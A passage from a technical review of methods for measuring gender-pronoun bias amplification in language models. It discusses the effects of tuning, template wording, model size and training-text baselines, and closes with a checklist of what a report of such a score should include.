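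The researchers conclude that the stereotype of "men's jobs" persists to some extent, and manual work did remain mostly male. But tuning also changed the order of occupations by gender ratio. Engineering was slightly more male than repair work in the training text but far more female than repair work in the Instruct model's output. The correlation with the training text fell to moderate or low.

Some of the change may come from the difference in prompts. The base model continued sentences, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]."

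The tuning text doesn't offer a simple explanation either. In the supervised examples, 61% of the gendered associations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma but still male. Installation and repair leaned slightly female there, at 52%, yet women made up only about a fifth of that sector in the tuned model's output. (The sector also includes restaurateurs, apparently by mistake, so the 52% may not describe repair work very well.)

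A count of the whole text is the wrong baseline for preference training, because direct preference optimization, the method used here, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Men were more common than women in both sets of answers, but the gap was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so training on the difference could push a model towards women. The researchers suggest this explanation, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the model with balanced pairs.

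The newer OLMo 3 also moved towards women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, from October 2026, tested the 7B base model and the model after each of three tuning stages. It used 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, and generated 20 stories for each combination at each of four temperatures, for a total of 9,600 stories. A second model then judged the main character's gender. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

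The odds of a female character rose at each of the three tuning stages, reaching 3.14 times the base model's odds after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This increase would raise a 50% female share to 76% but a 1% share only to 3%, so carpentry remains overwhelmingly male. The difference between the tuned and base models is clear, but the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain because the margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily.

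Temperature mattered about as much as tuning. In the study's regression, the odds of a female character were about 2.6 times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0. This increase would be expected if the model already favoured women in most of these occupations, because low temperatures exaggerate a majority. The study of OLMo 7B included no temperature below 0.7, which may be one reason its settings seemed to matter so little.

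OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce in all but the most heavily male occupations. Even its base model did this, unlike the base model of OLMo 7B. The prompts may explain part of this difference, because they asked for a personal story about the worker's aspirations and challenges and listed gender among the details to fill in. The researchers counted gender only in the supervised tuning text, not in the much larger text that the base model learned from. The study therefore can't show whether the base model amplified the gender ratios in that larger text, though the text is public and someone could count them.

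Tuning may also make a model repeat its most common answer more often. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the same four versions of OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time for 17.8% of the prompts. That share of prompts rose to 35.8% after supervised tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after the last stage. Most of these preferences disappeared when Vo and colleagues put the same question into everyday scenarios. They didn't study gender, but a tuned model that nearly always writes "she" in one template may also lose that preference in an everyday scenario.

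A balanced output also doesn't prove that tuning has removed an association. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly three small tuned models internally represented a user as an expert. They report that demographic details affected this measure in cases where the reading level of the answers hardly changed. The evidence is weak for gender, however, because the caption to their main results reports no significant differences between gender groups.

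### Sentences without gendered words

If co-occurrence counts determine a model's choice of pronoun, a sentence whose words favour neither gender should produce no stereotyping. Belem and colleagues tested 28 models on male and female versions of such sentences. For "We appreciate that ___'s here", 22 models favoured the male version. In the main results, only 9% to 41% of the sentence pairs were balanced, depending on the model and the set of sentences. A pair counted as balanced if the model's probabilities for the two versions were within a factor of 1.65 of each other.

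To choose the sentences, the researchers scored words from the Pile using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. A word's value for "she" minus its value for "he" simplifies to

δ(w) = log[c(w, she) ÷ c(w, he)] − log[c(she) ÷ c(he)]

where c is a count. They had ChatGPT write sentences around 500 words with scores near zero, then removed any sentence containing a word with a strong score in either direction.

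The second term subtracts the overall ratio of "she" to "he". A score of zero therefore means that a word appears with each pronoun as often as the pronoun's overall frequency predicts, not necessarily equally often with both. If "he" makes up 70% of these pronouns in a corpus, a word with a score of zero has a Zhao ratio of 0.70 for "he". A model that reproduced this ratio would favour "he" by 2.3 to one, and the test would classify it as biased. The same would happen with any corpus where "he" has a share above about 62%. Low balance on this test is therefore evidence that a model is skewed, but not that it departs from its training text.

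The direction of the preferences provides more evidence. These figures are the percentage of pairs that leaned female minus the percentage that leaned male:

| | Up to 5 words | Up to 20 words | WinoBias, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | +30 | −55 |
| GPT-J 6B | +13 | +30 | −45 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | +37 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | +47 | −72 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −3 | −62 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | +7 | −65 |
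| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −3 | −63 |

On the WinoBias sentences, every model favored male pronouns, even after the researchers removed sentences with strongly gendered words. A general surplus of "he" in the training text could explain that result, but it can't explain why Pythia and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile itself, favored female pronouns on the new sentences.

Part of the reason may be technical. At least half of the shortest sentences begin with the pronoun, which a causal model can't score without a start token. The standard software for OPT, Llama 2 and Mixtral adds one, while the software for Pythia, GPT-J, MPT and OLMo normally doesn't. On the shortest sentences, the first group leaned male and the second leaned female, as one might expect if only the first group's scores included the general preference for "he". This would not explain everything, since Pythia still leaned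 female on the longer sentences, but anyone repeating the test should check whether the software adds a start token.

Belem and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't come only from gender-related words. Their results support this in a limited sense. Making the word filter stricter changed the balanced share of the shortest sentences by at most 1.33 points, so the most gendered word in a sentence had little influence there. But the filter checks one word at a time, and weak clues can add up. If their effects were independent, five words that each favour "he" by a factor of 1.15 would together favour it by two to one. The counts also ignore word order and whole phrases, which language models also learn.

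*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports a similar result for speech translation models with a known training set. The training text had a clear male skew for the terms studied, but no model closely followed the gender ratio of each term. The researchers think the models learned broader tendencies instead.

Co-occurrence counts are still useful for prediction, but these findings show their limits. The base OLMo 7B followed its training text closely across occupations, many of which are strongly associated with one gender. Where the associations are weak, the general frequency of the pronouns, the form of the sentence and the scoring software can matter more than the count.

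### Model size

The evidence doesn't show that larger models consistently amplify gender ratios more or less than smaller ones. Larger models fit their training text better, so they might reproduce its ratios more exactly, but they might also learn more of its stereotypes.

In 2021, DeepMind tested its Gopher models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how strongly it associated occupations with gender. A year later, Tal, Magar and Schwartz found that larger versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 had higher bias scores when they completed sentences. On Winogender, the larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors followed the stereotype.

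A larger model can make fewer stereotypical errors than a small one even when stereotypical errors are a larger share of its total. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 60 of them stereotypical, and a large one makes 40, 30 of them stereotypical. The stereotypical share rises from 60% to 75%, while the number of stereotypical errors halves. The share is more useful for understanding how a model fails, and the number for understanding how often it harms someone.

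The later results from Belem and colleagues show no trend with model size across six model families. On their shortest sentences, the balanced share was 23% for Llama 2 7B, 19% for 13B and 37% for 70B. For MPT, it fell from 22% at 7B to 9% at 30B. Removing duplicate documents from Pythia's training text also had no consistent effect.

None of these comparisons measures amplification, because none has a baseline ratio from the training text. They also mostly concern base models. Since then, the OLMo studies have shown that tuning can reverse a model's overall skew without changing the model's size, so comparing a small base model with a large chat model can't isolate the effect of size.

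### Commercial models

The training text of the leading commercial models is secret, so outside researchers can't calculate amplification relative to it. Studies of these models use other baselines or none.

In 2023, Kotek, Dockum and Sun found that models exaggerated gender stereotypes relative to job statistics and people's perceptions, but the models may simply have copied training text that was already more stereotyped than the workforce. More recent tests of story writing often find a surplus of women. These findings are compatible because a model can write about women more often in general and still link "she" to the nurse when it has to choose between a nurse and a doctor.

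*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares models with people in four languages, using a personality questionnaire. The largest difference came from Claude in Korean, which attributed more emotionality to women than to men by 2.04 standard deviations. The difference between Korean women and men was 0.41. Claude's figure is about twice the US difference of 0.98, so an American pattern carried over into Korean wouldn't fully explain it. This is strong evidence that Claude exaggerates the difference relative to people. But Claude's training text may exaggerate it too, and the study measures a personality trait, not pronouns.

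Vo and colleagues included two commercial models from 2026 in their test of arbitrary choices. Claude Sonnet 5 concentrated on one answer for 77.7% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol for 54.5%, both more than the open models after supervised tuning. If the commercial models also concentrate on one pronoun, their pronoun counts will be more one-sided than most training ratios. It is not known whether they do, and only the companies have the training text needed to measure the difference.

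## What can such a score show about a model's bias, and what can it not?

An amplification score can show that, on a particular set of sentences, a model favours a pronoun more strongly than a particular text does. Small changes to the sentences can change the score a lot. The score is also poor evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. It is most useful for studying how training text affects a model's pronoun probabilities.

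### Rewording the sentences

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, rewrote the Winogender sentences in ways that shouldn't affect gender bias. They added a clause ("The engineer, who just returned from the beach, informed the client..."), added an adjective, or replaced a word with a synonym. Five systems then decided who each pronoun referred to. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a system's answer changed when "he" became "she":

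| | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 5.83 | 5.83 | 16.66 | 15.41 | 9.16 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.50 | 5.50 | 14.75 | 23.50 | 10.08 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.33 | 8.00 | 15.00 | 15.75 | 8.83 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.92 | 5.37 | 15.57 | 25.45 | 9.75 |
| Synonyms | 7.92 | 7.50 | 17.92 | 15.83 | 12.08 |

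The large UnifiedQA model looks slightly less biased than the base one on the original sentences, but much more biased when a clause is added after the occupation. The original ranking was unreliable because the two models differ on only three of Winogender's 240 such pairs. But the large model's rise of 8 to 10 points is too big to dismiss as chance. Some of the adjectives, such as "beautiful" and "aggressive", have gender associations, so part of their effect may be real bias. The effect of mentioning a trip to the beach is harder to explain that way.

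Rewording can matter even more with masked models. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, applied Kurita and colleagues' prior-adjusted score to RoBERTa and counted the character traits that the model associated more with male words than with female ones:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is [trait]" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
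| "___ was [trait]" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "___ can be described as [trait]" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

A change of tense reverses the result. The scoring method probably exaggerates the instability, because it counts any trait with a score above zero as male, so a small shift across the scores can flip many traits at once. The prior also changes with the template. Average pronoun shares would probably vary less, but a tester would need to try more than one template to know.

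The score also depends on which occupations are tested. In another test, Selvam and colleagues checked whether models wrongly inferred "The man bought a bagel" from "The doctor bought a bagel". They repeated it 100 times, each time with a random tenth of the 164 occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their ranking could depend on which occupations were selected. Scores varied less with longer lists of occupations.

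Adding sentences helps less than it seems to if they reuse the same few templates. The usual margin of error treats each sentence as independent evidence, but 200 sentences made from 5 templates and 40 occupations are not independent. A better estimate of the standard error is

SE² = (template SD² ÷ number of templates) + (occupation SD² ÷ number of occupations) + (remaining SD² ÷ number of sentences)

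Suppose amplification has a standard deviation of 10 points between templates and 20 points between occupations, with 10 points of other variation. The margin of error is then about 11 points, while the usual calculation gives 3.4. Using 50 templates would reduce the true margin to about 7 points, most of it due to the choice of occupations. A tester can estimate the true margin by repeatedly drawing random sets of templates and occupations from the originals and recalculating the score.

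Sabir and colleagues measured how much their calibration error for DeepSeek-R1 8B varied between random subsets of WinoBias. The standard deviation was 0.038 for subsets of 50 sentences and 0.008 for subsets of 500. The second figure is too low because they drew each subset of 500 from only 771 sentences, so the subsets overlapped heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

Random seeds are a separate source of variation. To support a claim about a type of model, such as BERT, researchers need to test several versions trained from different seeds. Seshadri and colleagues mention a public set of 25 BERT models made for this purpose. Testing a single version is enough for a claim about one released model, since that is the version people use.

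### Does the score follow the training ratio?

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, tested whether bias scores rise as the training text becomes more male. They collected two million sentences for each gender from news and books, leaving out any that contained both male and female words. They then trained BERT and ALBERT further on 11 evenly spaced mixtures of these sentences, from entirely female to entirely male.

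Of the five bias measures compared, Kurita and colleagues' template score correlated least with the share of male sentences in the mixture, at 0.09 to 0.25 depending on the model and the text. The best measure, AULA, had correlations of 0.34 to 0.60. It scores every word of a stereotypical sentence without hiding any, and gives more weight to the words that receive more of the model's attention. With only 11 mixtures, a correlation must be about 0.6 to differ reliably from zero, so even the best result is uncertain. Still, the template score came last in all four combinations of model and text.

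Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the template score is inaccurate. But when they looked at the raw probabilities of "he" and "she" in "___ is a/an [occupation]", using neutral occupations such as "writer", the probability of "he" rose with the share of male sentences. When male and female sentences were evenly mixed, each pronoun had a probability of almost 0.5.

The prior adjustment probably explains the difference. More male sentences make "he" more likely whether the occupation is visible or hidden, so dividing one probability by the other removes most of the increase. This experiment varied overall skew, which the adjustment is meant to remove, so the low correlation is weak evidence against using the template score to measure stereotyping.

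Bartl and colleagues provide some evidence that the adjusted score responds to changes in training text. They trained BERT further on 4,454 Wikipedia passages with the genders swapped. In male-dominated occupations, the score for female words rose from −0.83 to 0.13, while the score for male words hardly changed (0.16 to 0.21). In female-dominated occupations, the score for male words rose from −0.68 to −0.14. The researchers note that the swapped text may have contained slightly more female words, which could explain part of the rise for female words.

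Kaneko and colleagues' raw probabilities also contain a sign of amplification. When fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the sentences were male, the pronoun of the more common gender had a higher probability than that gender's share. The comparison is rough, because the shares were based on words such as "mother" and "boyfriend" as well as pronouns, and both models had already learned from other text. A cleaner experiment would change the ratio for one occupation at a time and keep the rest of the text the same.

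### Predicting behaviour in use

Early work on this question used word embeddings and a measure called WEAT, which compares how close two groups of words, such as male and female names, are to words for careers or families. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with the bias of systems built on those embeddings. The two correlated positively only in very restricted settings, and the correlation was often zero or negative.

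*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both measures. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with the gap on WinoBias, but little or none with bias in detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the model's internal bias on WinoBias instead of on the text used for the task (r² = 0.025). These results suggest that a bias score can predict behaviour on closely related text but may not predict it elsewhere.

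Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, made a comparison closer to pronoun completion. Their short test gave a model a prompt such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female next words, including pronouns. They used the 40 WinoBias occupations and calculated three scores:

- neutrality, the average distance between the male and female shares;
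- skew, the average male share minus the average female share;
- stereotype, the average share for the stereotypical gender minus the share for the other.

They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short texts for people learning English, and calculated the same scores from the gender of the characters. They call these RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". The rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts, across seven models, were:

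| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. On the short test, the neutrality score ranked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the least biased of the three Llama 2 models. That model ranked least biased in only three of the nine results from longer texts, as many as would be expected by chance.

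With only seven models, these correlations are very imprecise. The 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The short test was also weak. "Accountant is" seldom continues with "he" or "his", and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM that Lum and colleagues used may have given pronouns too little probability for reliable shares. The correlations stayed low when Lum and colleagues tried ten short templates with Llama 2, but at least one of the other templates ("accountant is for") was no more natural. A test built on "The accountant said that ___" might work better.

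The longer tasks hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. This seems more important than the failure of the short test, because if bias in bedtime stories doesn't predict bias in English lessons, a model may not have one general level of gender bias for any test to measure.

More recent studies of decisions also show that a model can make a stereotyped association without it affecting the model's decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight current models to estimate people's social status from Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for surnames typical of the elite than for common surnames. The models then scored matched applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini,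 changing the surname had practically no effect on the scores. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which is again an imprecise estimate. The study concerns class, not gender, and the applications contained clear evidence of merit. A stereotype might matter more where there is less evidence.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as recruiters gave female candidates lower scores when job advertisements used stereotypically masculine wording. That wording was also closer to male words on WEAT. But gender made a negligible difference when the models took the job seeker's side, so the same associations affected one task and not the other.

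No study yet seems to compare pronoun completion with hiring decisions in current models. A company that wants to know whether its hiring tool is fair should test the tool itself, for example by submitting identical résumés under different names, as in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). For stories, a tester can check a score against readers' judgements. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) did this by asking three people which story in each of 100 pairs was more stereotyped.

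### What a pronoun preference means

Even when a score is stable, researchers still have to explain what is wrong with a high value. Lum and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Su Lin Blodgett and others, which found that papers on "bias" covered many different harms and often described them vaguely.

Stańczak and Augenstein separate representational harms, which come from discriminatory portrayals of a group, from allocational harms, which come from an unfair distribution of jobs, services or other resources. A pronoun test can provide evidence of representational harm. A general skew towards "he" under-represents women, and a preference for "she" only in sentences about nurses repeats a stereotype. The test can't show that a model would cause allocational harm, such as someone losing a job.

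The amplification score doesn't measure harm, since a model that exactly reproduces the gender ratios in its training text scores zero but can still reinforce a strong stereotype.

Guessing a pronoun can be reasonable when a system has to choose one and a mistake would do little harm, as when it fills a gap in a damaged recording. But the average error rate is a poor guide to whether a guess is acceptable. If 90% of nurses are women, a system that always writes "she" is wrong about only 10% of nurses, but that includes every man. In a reference letter, it would be better to ask, use the person's name, or write "they". If the text already states someone's gender, the system has no reason to guess.

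A test that allows only "he" and "she" also forces a guess that the model might otherwise avoid. In X's study, four models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max, always declined to infer status from a surname when they had the option. When they had to answer, all four associated high status more with elite surnames than with rare ones. A forced choice works well for detecting an association, but it doesn't show how often the model would act on it.

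Poorly written items make a score even harder to interpret. In 2021, Blodgett and others found logical and grammatical errors in widely used benchmarks, as well as items that mixed up race, culture and nationality. In one item from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences, a model must complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". Both sensible answers generalise about girls, so the model can avoid generalising only by choosing "fish". Pronoun blanks have fewer of these problems, but the tester still has to check that each pronoun can refer only to the intended person.

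### "They" and newer pronouns

Stańczak and Augenstein warn that treating gender as binary can lead systems to misgender non-binary people or leave them out. A score based only on "he" and "she" can't detect either problem. There is reason to check, because earlier research cited in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) found that language models performed worse with gender-neutral pronouns than with "he" and "she".

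Adding "they" to the list brings back the problem of singular and plural meanings. The verb doesn't distinguish them, because both take "are" and "were". One solution is an ending that fits only one person, as in "The accountant said that they were an only child". A masked model can use the ending directly, and with a causal model the tester can score the whole sentence. The baseline is harder, because someone has to decide whether each "they" in the corpus refers to the accountant. Labelling a random sample is probably most practical.

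Newer pronouns such as "xe" are so rare that their corpus ratio will be close to zero for every occupation. They will never pass the Zhao cutoff, so the original formula would exclude them even if the model never used them. A more sensible test is to give the model a passage that already refers to someone as "xe" and measure whether it continues to do so, since this blank, unlike most pronoun blanks, has a right answer.

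### German and Japanese

In Bartl and colleagues' German test, the form of the occupation revealed the gender of the hidden word, as in "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau" ("my mother, the firefighter"). Female words scored higher than male ones, probably because feminine forms usually have a distinct ending, "-in", while masculine forms are unmarked.

A German test could instead hide the occupation in a sentence that doesn't reveal the person's gender and compare the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms. The baseline might be easier to count than in English, because a feminine form shows the worker's gender without a pronoun. Masculine forms are less reliable, since German speakers also use them for people of unknown gender and for mixed groups.

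Japanese speakers often leave pronouns out, and the words for "he" and "she" can also mean "boyfriend" and "girlfriend". A co-occurrence count would therefore mix the two meanings. For example, an office worker who mentions her boyfriend could add to the male count for office workers.

Sabir and Sharma built their Japanese test from 15 stereotypes about men and 15 about women, such as "tech enthusiast" and "good at cooking". GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each, and the tested models chose the pronouns. Before any adjustment with embeddings, the share of male pronouns was 0.37 for one Japanese model and 0.81 for another. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 0.50, because half of the sentences describe stereotypes about men. The second model must have chosen "he" in more than 60% of the sentences about women's stereotypes, which indicates a strong skew toward male pronouns.

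The test also has a faulty item. "Modest" is on both lists, so the 20 sentences based on it have no clear stereotypical answer. This mistake is easy to make when a test uses cultural stereotypes instead of occupations, which can at least be checked against labour statistics.

### What the test does well

The two sentences in a pronoun test differ only in the pronoun, so the difference in their scores can't come from the topic or the length. Sabir and colleagues also had six models score freer text, in the form of whole image captions. The models' calibration errors were all between 0.178 and 0.183 on one set of captions, but ranged from 0.076 to 0.327 on the GenderLex sentences. The researchers conclude that longer text adds noise. That is plausible, but the results could also mean that differences between the models matter less outside templates.

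Pronoun tests also take little computation. With an open model, a single run gives an exact probability, whereas Lum and colleagues needed at least 30 texts for every combination of occupation, task and model. A tester can count the same phrase in the training text, change the text, retrain the model and measure the result. It would be much harder to trace a hiring decision or a whole story back to the training text this way.

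These advantages make the test a good tool for research and for finding problems early. Selvam and colleagues point out that Winogender's creators intended it to reveal bias, not to prove that a system has none. The same limit applies to amplification scores. A high score that stays high after rewording is good evidence that the model has exaggerated an association. But a model that scores near zero can still have strong stereotypes or treat people unfairly in another task.

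### What a report of the score should include

A reader can interpret an amplification score only if the report states:

- the exact model, including whether it is a base or tuned version, and how many training runs the result covers;
- every template and occupation, and how the researchers checked that the pronoun refers to the worker;
- the pronouns compared, their total probability, and the treatment of "they";
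- how the researchers obtained the probabilities, including any temperature setting or prior adjustment;
- the baseline text, the counting rule, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample of mentions;
- the formula, its direction, and the model's general shift towards one pronoun;
- the corpus ratio and the model's ratio for each occupation, as well as the average;
- a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of both templates and occupations;
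- the language and the use to which the conclusion applies, the harm that concerns the researchers, and any evidence that the score predicts it.
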